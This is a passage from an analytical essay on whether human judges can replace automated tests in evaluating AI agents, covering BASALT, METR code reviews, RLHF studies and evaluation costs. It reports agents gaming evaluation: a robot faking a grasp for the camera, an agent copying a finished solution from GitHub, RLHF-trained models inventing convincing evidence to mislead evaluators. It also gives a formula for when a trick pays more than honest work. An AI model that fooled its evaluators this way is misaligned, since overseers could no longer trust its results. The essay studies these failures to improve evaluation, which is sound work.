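In their proposal, Shah and colleagues allowed any method and wrote that participants "should be optimizing for how the raters will judge their agents", rather than for what the organisers cared about. This was fair to the entrants, who could not be expected to guess the organisers' private standards, but it also meant that exploiting the judges' mistakes did not break the rules.

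The first baseline agent had learned to walk towards existing waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but it seldom made one. If a judge had liked a picture of an existing waterfall and not noticed that the agent never poured any water, the agent would have won under the proposal's rule despite skipping half of the task. The factual questions in the 2022 questionnaire made this mistake less likely.

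BASALT therefore provides only weak evidence for premise 2, that a person who judges the behaviour notices when it departs from the designer's intention. The organisers' two retrospectives describe no agent that won by deceiving the judges, but the main comparison was between agents, with no independent measure of success to check the verdicts against. The agents were also poor at the tasks, and the developer of an agent that can barely build a wall will probably gain more by teaching it to build than by teaching it to fake a building convincingly. A much stronger agent, whose developer could consult the judges thousands of times, would be a harder test of the premise.

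### Making the judgements reusable

After the 2022 competition, Milani and colleagues turned its data into a standing benchmark, *BEDD*, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2023. It contains the human demonstrations, the videos of 15 agents and the two humans, and all 3,049 comparisons. Each comparison includes an overall verdict, a written reason for it, at least one factual question about what the players did, and several questions about which player did something better. Counting every question separately gives 27,905 judgements.

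The questions differ by task. For the animal pen, judges answered six factual questions, including whether animals could escape, whether the pen had a gate and whether it stood next to a house. These answers can help a developer find out why an agent lost. For example, GoUp's agent had trouble finding caves in the cave task but was reasonably good at searching areas likely to have them. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector may have been the problem.

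They also recommend using the random agent to check the judges. It should do badly on every question except the one about harm to the village, because an agent that achieves almost nothing has little chance to do damage. The agent that returned empty responses passed some of τ-bench's airline tasks for much the same reason. In BASALT, harm is only one of many questions, and a judge who sees an agent wander without building anything can still rate it worse overall.

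A researcher with a new agent can have judges compare its videos with the stored videos of the other 17, then add the new verdicts to the old ones, without paying anyone to compare the old agents with each other again. But judges always compare attempts made from the same seed, so the new agent has to run in the same worlds as the old ones. The paper therefore lists the 11 test seeds for each task.

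Anyone can now open those 44 worlds, find the nearest cave in each and write a script that walks straight to it. The competition's test seeds were new to the entrants, but BEDD's are published, and it depends on researchers to treat them as though they were new. Human judges would do little to expose such a script, because they would see an agent head directly for a cave and reasonably prefer it to one that had to search.

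Milani and colleagues also worry about overfitting to the tasks. They warn that releasing all the data and code may lead researchers to concentrate on these few tasks and produce "a false signal of progress", and they call for more tasks that code cannot score. They propose automated judging as an aid during development, but their rules still require human judges for the final evaluation.

### The same tasks with a success rate

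Few BASALT results seem to have appeared since BEDD. One is in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent called Mirror on the four tasks. Mirror uses a video model to generate a short clip of what a good player would see next, and a second model to work out which keys and mouse movements would produce it. The researchers adapted the video model to each task using the BASALT demonstrations. The second model learned from scratch from five hours of the agent's own play, without a reward function or any record of the keys people had pressed.

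Ryu and colleagues counted how often each agent met fixed criteria for success, instead of asking judges to compare videos. Mirror found a cave in 82 per cent of its attempts and completed the waterfall task in 36 per cent, but it never completed the pen or house tasks. The agents' percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 11, the number of seeds that BEDD lists for each task, so one more success would raise a score by about nine percentage points.

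Ryu and colleagues also report success rates for three of the 2022 entries, which makes it possible to set them beside the judges' ratings.

| Agent | Cave: rating | Cave: success | Waterfall: rating | Waterfall: success | House: rating | House: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | 0.31 | 36% | 1.21 | 36% | 1.11 | 91% |
| UniTeam | 0.56 | 64% | −0.10 | 0% | 0.04 | 0% |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | 27% | −0.32 | 0% | −0.36 | 0% |
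| Humans | 1.94 and 2.52 | 95% | 1.94 and 2.42 | 100% | 2.28 and 2.34 | 100% |

The two measures mostly agree about which agent is better. By both measures, UniTeam leads GoUp on the cave, and GoUp leads on the waterfall and the house. This is some reassurance that the judges were responding to whether the agents did the task, though it is modest because the table covers only three agents and the differences between them are mostly large.

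On the house-building task, the two measures give very different impressions of how close GoUp came to human performance. Its scripts built a house that met the criteria in 91 per cent of attempts, so a developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the task was nearly solved. The judges placed GoUp more than a point below both humans. They were comparing qualities such as location, style and choice of blocks, and a house can be much worse than another on these and still meet the criteria.

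Comparisons can also separate agents that all fail. UniTeam and KAIROS both have a success rate of zero on the waterfall and house tasks, but the judges rated UniTeam higher on both. This can help a developer whose agent is still far from completing a task, provided the gap is larger than the noise in the ratings.

In the waterfall task, Ryu and colleagues observed that GoUp's agent sometimes froze underwater after placing the water, whereas Mirror swam out. Even so, both agents succeeded 36 per cent of the time. They describe Mirror's waterfalls as diverse and similar to those people make, but did not ask judges to compare its pictures with GoUp's.

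## What human judges catch and what they miss

BASALT provides little evidence about how often human judges fail to notice an agent's tricks. Later studies provide some, either by comparing people's verdicts on an agent's work with the results of automatic tests or by giving people work with faults that the researchers already know about.

### Judging by purpose

A scoring program applies only the conditions its programmer wrote down, while a judge who knows what the task is for can also assess behaviour that nobody thought to mention. For example, the waterfall instructions don't forbid the agent from taking its picture with its head underwater, but a judge who sees a blue blur will mark it down.

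*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. These choices train a reward model, a network that predicts which clip a person would prefer, and the agent learns behaviour that the model scores highly.

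According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, teaching Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and a few other quantities. The robot trained with it did flip, but OpenAI considered it a lot less elegant than the one trained on human choices. The formula had no term for elegance, which the person choosing between clips could judge without defining.

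However, people have to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it trains. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. A reward model trained only on old clips is another programmatic reward, and an agent can find behaviour that the model scores wrongly. For a benchmark, this means that people have to look at each new agent, because judgments of earlier agents don't cover a trick that only the new one uses.

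### METR's reviews of code that passed its tests

Many software projects have both automatic tests and maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, so human judgement and tests can be compared directly. In August 2025, METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. METR scored the agent with tests that those programmers had written and the agent never saw. The agent passed them 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

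METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that the project could not accept any of them as they stood, even the four that had passed every test. The table shows the share of attempts with each kind of defect.

| Defect | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
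| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of these defects. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt acceptable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, which is about a third of the time the original programmers spent on a whole task. Both estimates are rough. METR's staff compared the agent's work with the human version and did not consult the original programmers.

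In one task, an agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. Its function passed a thorough set of 26 tests, and METR considered it functionally identical to the human-written one. But it duplicated a function already in the project, ran unnecessary checks on its inputs, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

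METR's reviewers also checked what the agent did while it worked, and discovered that in several runs it had found the human programmer's finished solution on GitHub, the public website where the project keeps its code. METR excluded these runs. The tests could not catch this because a copied solution passes all of them, and it may well impress a reviewer who sees only the final code.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models for problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' tests, so METR told them that the changes had passed an automatic grader and asked them not to penalise a change for not adding tests.

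The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent becomes 50 per cent. The test scores need no correction because all the human changes pass the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted approval rates. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for how often they reject human work.

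The maintainers' strictness may explain the low approval rate for human changes. They rated those changes as 90 per cent of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the rejections must have been over final details. METR therefore repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80 per cent of the way there. The models' scores were still about half their scores on the tests.

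METR notes that the agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises the work after a maintainer comments on it. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now about a year old.

### Gaming or a stricter standard

Neither study shows that the agents whose work reviewers rejected had gamed the tests. The maintainers could reject a change because it did not solve the problem, broke other code, or was poor code. Rejections for the first two reasons point to weak tests, since tests are supposed to catch those failures, but the tests never covered code quality. In all three cases, the agent may have made an honest attempt.

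Some of the standards were not in the request. In the 2025 study, METR told the agent to run the project's formatting checks but did not mention documentation. A reviewer who marks the agent down for missing documentation is applying the project's customs, which an experienced contributor would know. In another task, the agent wrote a function that returned a list, while the human version returned nothing. The instructions did not specify a return value, and the tests did not check for one.

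If developers were overfitting to the tests, the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval should widen as developers kept tuning their models. METR found that adjusted approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These data are too noisy to show whether the gap is growing.

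METR's results therefore support the claim that skilled reviewers notice defects in work that passes automatic tests, which is narrower than premise 2. The results do not show how many defects the reviewers missed, because METR's method counted a faulty change as a success if it got past both the tests and the maintainer.

### What the judge cannot see

In an experiment described in a 2017 OpenAI post, people trained a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. People judging from the picture approved of both false and real grasps, so the training gave the robot no reason to learn the real one, which was presumably harder.

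More careful judges would hardly have helped, because the picture did not contain the information they needed. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, but they could do this only after someone had noticed the trick.

The BASALT house task could produce a similar case. An agent might build four neat walls and a roof in the village's style and put a wooden door on the front, but leave solid stone behind the door so that nobody can get in. It then steps back to show the house, as the instructions require. A rival agent builds an uglier house with a door that opens into a room. Judges who watch both videos might prefer the sealed house, say, 60 per cent of the time.

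More judges would make this result more precise but would not correct it. The 60 per cent figure has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 comparisons and about half a point with 10,000. With the larger sample, the organisers could be almost certain that judges prefer a house nobody can enter to one that works.

A mistake about the sealed door favours the same agent every time, so a developer can benefit from it whether or not she knows why her agent wins. Random lapses of attention favour neither agent, and their effect on the ranking fades as comparisons accumulate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such lapses by assuming that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the right choice is.

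The organisers could ask the judges whether a player can enter through the door. A careful judge would answer that she can't tell, while a hurried one would see a door and say yes. The organisers could also require the agent to walk in and out before the video ends, or use code to look for a walkable path between the inside and the outside. The code check would reject every sealed house, but it would accept a house with a hole in the wall and no door, a flaw any judge would notice.

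To choose any of these remedies, the organisers first have to think of the sealed door, just as a programmer writing a reward function would. They could instead let the judge walk around the finished village herself, where she might try the door as anyone visiting a house would. Human judgement is most useful against unforeseen tricks when the judge can decide what to inspect, and a fixed video takes away much of that freedom.

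### Answers that look right

People can also approve bad work when they have all the relevant evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes this worse. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general method Christiano and colleagues used, and developers now apply it widely to language models.

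The experiment had two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than most people can read in that time. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write tests and run the program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes before and after training.

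For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they approximated human approval by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program. This reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

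| Task and reward | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first setting, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

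Carelessness does not explain the change, since the evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Those programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied more on testing. They wrote three to five tests per program, and some incorrect programs passed them all. On the passages, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as plausible statistics, and contradicted themselves less.

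Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that flaws in the training setup may have caused much of this. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could not tell a true answer from a plausible one. The code also shortened the passages, and the critics estimate that this left 86 to 88 per cent of the examples without enough information to settle the question. Without that information, a model can learn little except how to sound convincing.

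The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and they found no sign that the language model was exploiting the reward model. In another run, they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer language model and the smaller changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the exploitation did not return, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result.

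Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information by design, to reflect how people evaluate long texts. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper does not mention this limit. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how often ordinary training does so. They did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model, so the evaluators' errors still stand as a measure of how people judged those answers. This result is a warning for benchmarks because it shows that answers can become more convincing to experienced evaluators without becoming more correct.

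### People checking agents at work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people missed most of the hidden faults in a coding agent's work, although nobody had trained the agent to mislead. Thirty-six people each completed six Python tasks with the agent. On two of the tasks, the researchers had the agent produce code with a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the checks provided. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

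The judges found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, so asking judges how sure they are would have done little to identify the bad verdicts.

The six beginners resolved 17 per cent of the defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 per cent, and the seven advanced programmers 57 per cent. Frequent use of AI agents did not help. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. The success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen their first results. The type of fault mattered at least as much as skill, with success rates from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another.

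In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm asked it, among other things, how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had guessed a price it could not find, and only three of those six participants noticed. Another participant, ordering a pizza, read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

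A second study gave 12 people finished answers to check. They identified 39 per cent of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two formats, so the formats may not account for the whole difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

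Looking at the agent's steps did expose the copying at METR, where staff were looking for a specific forbidden act. The people checking the browser agent had to notice a wrong assumption or a page it had never opened, which are easy to miss when the listed steps look sensible.

### Judges with help from AI

Judges could use an AI model to search for faults that they would miss alone. But a judge who just defers to the model's answer adds nothing, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people may do this when the answer comes with a persuasive explanation.

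The experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggest that the kind of help raters get from a model affects their accuracy. Raters who saw the model's judgement together with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the cases the model got wrong. This did not happen when they saw only the evidence or two opposing arguments.

Presenting an agent's work more clearly can also make judges more confident without making them much more accurate. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their final accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error. The study had only 12 participants, too few to reliably detect a modest gain in accuracy.

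### When premise 2 holds

A person is likely to notice that an agent has departed from the designer's intention when she understands the task's purpose and has the access, skill and time to inspect the result herself. She also needs evidence other than the agent's own account. METR's maintainers nearly met these conditions, since they knew their projects and reviewed the code itself. A crowd worker watching a video of a house, or an evaluator with three minutes for a long passage, falls far short of them.

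She does not have to catch every trick. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability h, and a trick earns full marks unless the judge catches it, which she does with probability c. The trick then pays whenever

1 − c > h.

For an agent that succeeds honestly half the time, a judge who catches 39 per cent of tricks leaves cheating ahead, at 61 per cent against 50. If she catches 60 per cent, honesty does better. (The 39 per cent comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose defects were planted faults and not tricks, so it serves only as an illustration.)

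Several judges can raise the catch rate if they miss different things. If three judges each have an independent 39 per cent chance of catching a trick, at least one will catch it about 77 per cent of the time. To benefit from this, the organisers have to take a lone objection seriously, because a majority vote would usually overrule it. But if all three watch the same video of the sealed house, the second and third judges add almost nothing.

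Organisers can estimate the catch rate by planting faults, such as a sealed house among the real entries, and counting how many judges object. The estimate would apply only to faults of that kind, since catch rates varied widely between Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks. Organisers would also have to measure the rate again whenever developers had trained or selected agents on the judges' approval. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 30 per cent of the wrong programs before the model's training and 48 per cent after it.

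## What human evaluation costs

According to premise 3, a human judgement costs far more than a programmatic check, so developers can use it far less often. The price difference is hard to dispute for a single judgement, since running unit tests involves no wages. But a single judgement seldom tells a developer much. To find out whether a change has improved her agent, she has to run the new version, often many times, and pay for enough judgements to tell a real improvement from noise.

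### What the BASALT organisers paid

The 2021 proposal estimated a cost of $100 per submission. In 2022, Milani and colleagues spent $14,849 comparing the 15 agents and two human players, or about $870 per player. That was nearly nine times the estimate, although the organisers had by then switched from contractors to crowd workers.

The organisers expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, a rate of $15 an hour. Workers took 5.12 minutes on average, so they earned nearly $44 an hour. The 3,049 comparisons that passed the quality check took 273 hours, or about 5.4 minutes each. The whole bill came to $4.87 per usable comparison, 30 per cent more than the fee. The extra includes bonuses for workers who helped debug the questionnaire, and perhaps payment for some of the 417 answers the organisers threw out.

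Paying judges a fixed fee per answer rewards speed. An attempt at the house task can last 12 minutes, so a pair of videos can run to 24, and the judge must then answer nine questions and write a reason. Judges spent just over six minutes on the average house comparison. Some attempts end early, but judges probably also skipped through some of the videos, so cheap judgements may be less careful.

The bill also leaves out the organisers' own work. They wrote the Minecraft quiz, built the website where judges watched the videos, and checked the judges' 3,466 written reasons to find bad answers. Just reading those would take about 19 hours at 20 seconds each. Milani and colleagues have since released the website's code, which spares later researchers part of this work.

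The delay can matter more than the money, because a developer who waits weeks for a score can't use it to guide her daily work. The 65 workers spent 273 hours in total, just over four hours each, but the organisers collected their answers between November 2022 and January 2023. The 2021 timetable had allowed two weeks for judging and two more for checking the winners' code. Shah and colleagues announced the winners about a week before the December workshop, roughly three weeks later than planned, even though fewer agents than expected had entered. They blamed new and untested systems for some of the trouble, but advised future organisers to leave three months between the submission deadline and the workshop.

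The public leaderboard relied on volunteers. Shah and colleagues expected a team to spend one or two hours comparing other teams' agents for each new set of agents it submitted, which is enough time for 11 to 22 comparisons at the 2022 judges' speed. Since each comparison involves two agents, every submission would receive about 22 to 45 on average, spread over four tasks. The 2022 players averaged about 360 each, so the leaderboard would probably have been unreliable even if every team had done its share.

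### How many comparisons a small improvement needs

Suppose a developer changes her waterfall agent and asks judges to compare the new version with the old one. Let p be the share of decisive comparisons, those that don't end in a draw, that the new version would win in the long run. If the change made no difference, p is 0.5. She wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference that isn't there, in either direction, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of decisive comparisons she needs is approximately

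n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent and 80 per cent she chose. If p is 0.55, the numerator is about 1.95 and the denominator is 0.0025, so she needs about 780 decisive comparisons.

Draws further raise the number of comparisons she needs. In the 2022 pen and house tasks, 44 per cent of comparisons were draws. At that rate, she has to pay for about 1,400 comparisons to get enough decisive ones. These take 125 hours and, at $4.87 each, cost $6,800, just under the $7,000 that GoUp received for winning the competition. The table repeats the calculation for other win rates.

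| True win rate of the new version | Decisive comparisons | Comparisons including draws | Judges' time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 84 | 8 hours | $400 |
| 60% | 194 | 350 | 31 hours | $1,700 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,400 | 125 hours | $6,800 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 8,800 | 780 hours | $43,000 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 35,000 | 3,100 hours | $171,000 |

Halving an agent's lead over 50 per cent roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to confirm it. A developer can check a large improvement in a day, but many changes to an agent are small, and confirming one could take more work than making it. With the 80 per cent draw rate of 2021, even the 55 per cent case would take about 3,900 comparisons and 350 hours.

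The organisers, Milani and colleagues, collected extra answers for the pen and house tasks because so many were draws. They needed 914 comparisons to get 510 decisive ones for the pen task, but only 722 to get 521 for the cave task.

A competition needs fewer comparisons for each pair of agents, because a rating model also uses each agent's results against others. The 17 players in 2022 formed 136 pairs, so each pair was compared only five or six times per task on average. That was enough to separate the humans from the agents, but probably not the second team from the third, whose average scores differed by 0.07.

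The formula is also valid only if the comparisons are independent, and hiring more judges does not guarantee this. The standing benchmark has 11 landscapes per task. With one attempt in each, 1,400 comparisons would mean showing each of the same 11 pairs of videos to about 127 judges. Suppose the new version does better in 55 per cent of all landscapes. Its share of wins in a sample of 11 has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so even perfect judges could not detect the improvement. The developer needs to run both versions in hundreds of new landscapes.

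A programmatic test is subject to the same noise. With the same error rates, distinguishing a 55 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one takes about 1,565 independent runs of each version. Scoring the runs with code costs very little, so the expense depends on the cost of each run. In Minecraft, a run takes a few minutes of computer time.

### Paying experts

A judge of legal or engineering work has to know the profession. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. The people who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI recruited more experts to judge the results on 220 of the tasks. A judge from the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled work by models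 and by a human professional.

A comparison took more than an hour on average. An expert's first judgment of a given task took 109 minutes, which Patwardhan and colleagues price at $86 using the median wage for each occupation. They say this probably understates the market rate for such experienced people.

The researchers had each model attempt every task three times and three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Judging one model costs about $94,000 if each comparison takes an hour at the same wages, or $170,000 at $86 per comparison. At an hour per comparison, judging all seven models in the study would take nearly 14,000 hours, or almost seven years of full-time work for one person. The true total may be lower, because an expert could rank more than two pieces of work in one sitting.

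Even at this price, the verdicts are noisy. Two experts who judged the same work agreed 70.8 per cent of the time, on a measure that counts a win against a tie as half an agreement. Random verdicts with no ties would agree 50 per cent of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and experts made independent mistakes, this rate would mean that each expert was right about 82 per cent of the time, and the majority of three would be right about 92 per cent of the time. But the experts also considered style and layout, where two competent professionals may simply prefer different things, and a third judge can't help find the right answer if there isn't one.

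OpenAI also trained a model judge, which agreed with the experts 65.7 per cent of the time, about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

Judging is unlikely to become cheaper as models improve on those in the study, which are now more than a year old. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work the experts could easily tell from a professional's. As model work becomes harder to distinguish from professional work, experts disagree more often, so a reliable result takes more comparisons.

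Patwardhan and colleagues also tried a prompt, about a page long, that told GPT-5 to check its documents for errors and bad formatting, and its win rate rose by about five percentage points. Suppose a developer asked experts to confirm a similar improvement by comparing the new version directly with the old one, and the new version's true win rate was 55 per cent. The 780 decisive comparisons needed would cost between $37,000 and $67,000.

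*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, also relied on people to judge the finished work. Someone who commissions a design or a report normally opens the files and decides whether they are what she asked for, since she has no hidden tests to run on them. A benchmark of such work has to pay somebody to do the same for each project and each agent, and a project that takes days to produce may take a long time to inspect.

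### When the agent costs more than the judge

An agent may now work for hours on a single task, and the developer pays for the model's use throughout, whether a person or a program scores the result. This weakens the usual argument for programmatic tests, which is that another score costs almost nothing once someone has written the scorer. That was roughly true when tests consisted of short questions.

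Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. They cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once. Running agents in parallel doesn't lower the bill, because they use the models just as much.

The average run cost $1.84, but costs varied widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the range for several benchmarks on the leaderboard. One pass through a set of 50 SWE-bench Verified problems cost between $4 and $1,600, depending on the model, the software around it and how much text it was allowed to process. On GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, the most expensive pass cost $2,829. Spending more did not reliably improve results. On a test of web browsing, an agent that cost $1,577 got 40 per cent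 of the tasks right, while one that cost $171 got 42 per cent.

A single run may also be too few. On τ-bench, the customer-service test, an agent's score can fall from 60 per cent on one attempt to 25 per cent if it has to succeed on all eight attempts. Repeating the leaderboard's runs eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers have cut the cost of older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 by keeping only the most informative questions. Hugging Face estimates the equivalent saving for agent benchmarks at a factor of 2 to 3.5.

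Developers can save money by stopping the agent early, but this may give a misleading score. In March 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results suggesting that models tested with a modest amount of computing look less capable at cyber tasks than they are. It has since warned that tests with the same limits may now miss substantial gains.

These costs weaken premise 3 but don't refute it. Paying experts the average GDPval wage to spend an hour judging each of the leaderboard's 21,730 runs would have added about $1 million to a bill of $40,000. Using BASALT's crowd workers instead would have added about $106,000. Human judging is still much more expensive than code for the average run, but the gap narrows as runs get longer.

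Automatic scoring isn't always cheap either. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, and a model judge grades its work against thousands of criteria. According to Hugging Face, running an agent built on OpenAI's o1 cost about $8,000, and grading it with a smaller model cost $1,320. With o1 as the judge, grading would have cost about $16,600, about twice as much as running the agent. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so current prices will differ.

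### The price of one more look

A developer who tunes an agent against a test pays for the whole evaluation for every new score. The table separates the cost of running one agent from the cost of scoring its behavior.

| Test | Scorer | Running the agent | Scoring the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Code | $0.31 to $180 | Little, and included |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 problems | Code | $4 to $1,600 | Little, and included |
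| PaperBench, 20 papers | Model judge | About $8,000 | About $1,320 |
| BASALT, four tasks | Crowd workers | About $7 | About $1,750 |
| GDPval, 220 tasks three times | Experts | About $500 | $94,000 to $170,000 |

The running costs for the last two tests are estimates. In BASALT, attempting each task once in 11 landscapes takes at most 4.6 hours of play. That costs about $7 if the game runs at normal speed on a graphics processor rented for $1.50 an hour, the rate Hugging Face assumes for a mid-range one. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a professional's work on a GDPval task cost $361 on average, 474 times as much as GPT-5's, so the model's work cost about 76 cents a task.

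Scoring one new agent on BASALT costs twice the $870 per player spent in the 2022 competition. Each comparison then helped rate two players. When a developer later tests one new agent, each comparison helps rate only that agent, because the other player already has a rating. She has to pay for about 360 comparisons to match the number each 2022 player appeared in.

In BASALT and GDPval, judging accounts for almost the whole cost of another evaluation, so replacing people with code would make evaluations hundreds of times cheaper. The saving is proportionally smaller for a coding agent that is expensive to run. If a programmer spends half an hour reviewing each of the 50 code changes and earns $47 an hour, the average wage implied by the GDPval figures, the reviews cost about $1,200. The table below shows how many full evaluations a developer could buy with $10,000.

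| Agent | Scored by code | Scored by code and reviewed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest, $4 per pass | 2,500 | 8 |
| Most expensive, $1,600 per pass | 6 | 3 |

With the cheap agent, human review reduces the number of looks the developer can afford from thousands to a handful, as expected from premise 3. The expensive agent costs so much to run that she can afford only six looks even without a reviewer, and human review halves that number.

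Precise scores from human evaluation are expensive, but a developer who accepts rough ones can afford many of them. A hundred BASALT comparisons cost about $490. At a draw rate of 44 per cent, 56 of them are decisive, enough to estimate a win rate with a standard error of about seven percentage points. That would reveal a large improvement but give almost no information about a small one.

A developer's budget also affects how much the price deters her. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million. Twenty rounds of GDPval at $170,000 each would cost $3.4 million, or about 7 per cent of the lower figure. A large company could pay that if it cared enough about the score, but a university group would struggle to pay for one round. The companies with the most to gain from a high score can therefore also best afford repeated human evaluation.

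BASALT entrants had no access to the final judges before the deadline, but the rules encouraged them to find other sources of human feedback. At 2022 prices, a team could have hired its own crowd workers to make 1,000 comparisons for less than $5,000.

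## How repeated evaluation produces overfitting

According to premise 4, fewer consultations leave less room for overfitting. A BASALT team with 1,000 comparisons could use them all to evaluate one version of its agent or divide them among 50 versions, but the highest score would be much less trustworthy if they were divided. The risk of overfitting therefore depends on both the number of scores and the number of comparisons behind each one.

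### Chance, tastes and tasks

Suppose the team's judges compare several new versions of the waterfall agent with the old one, and the best of them wins 62 per cent of its decisive comparisons. Part of this lead may be due to chance. Judges get distracted, or guess when they have no preference, and these random errors have probably helped the highest-scoring version more than the others. The team can check for this by showing the same videos to new judges drawn from the same rater pool.

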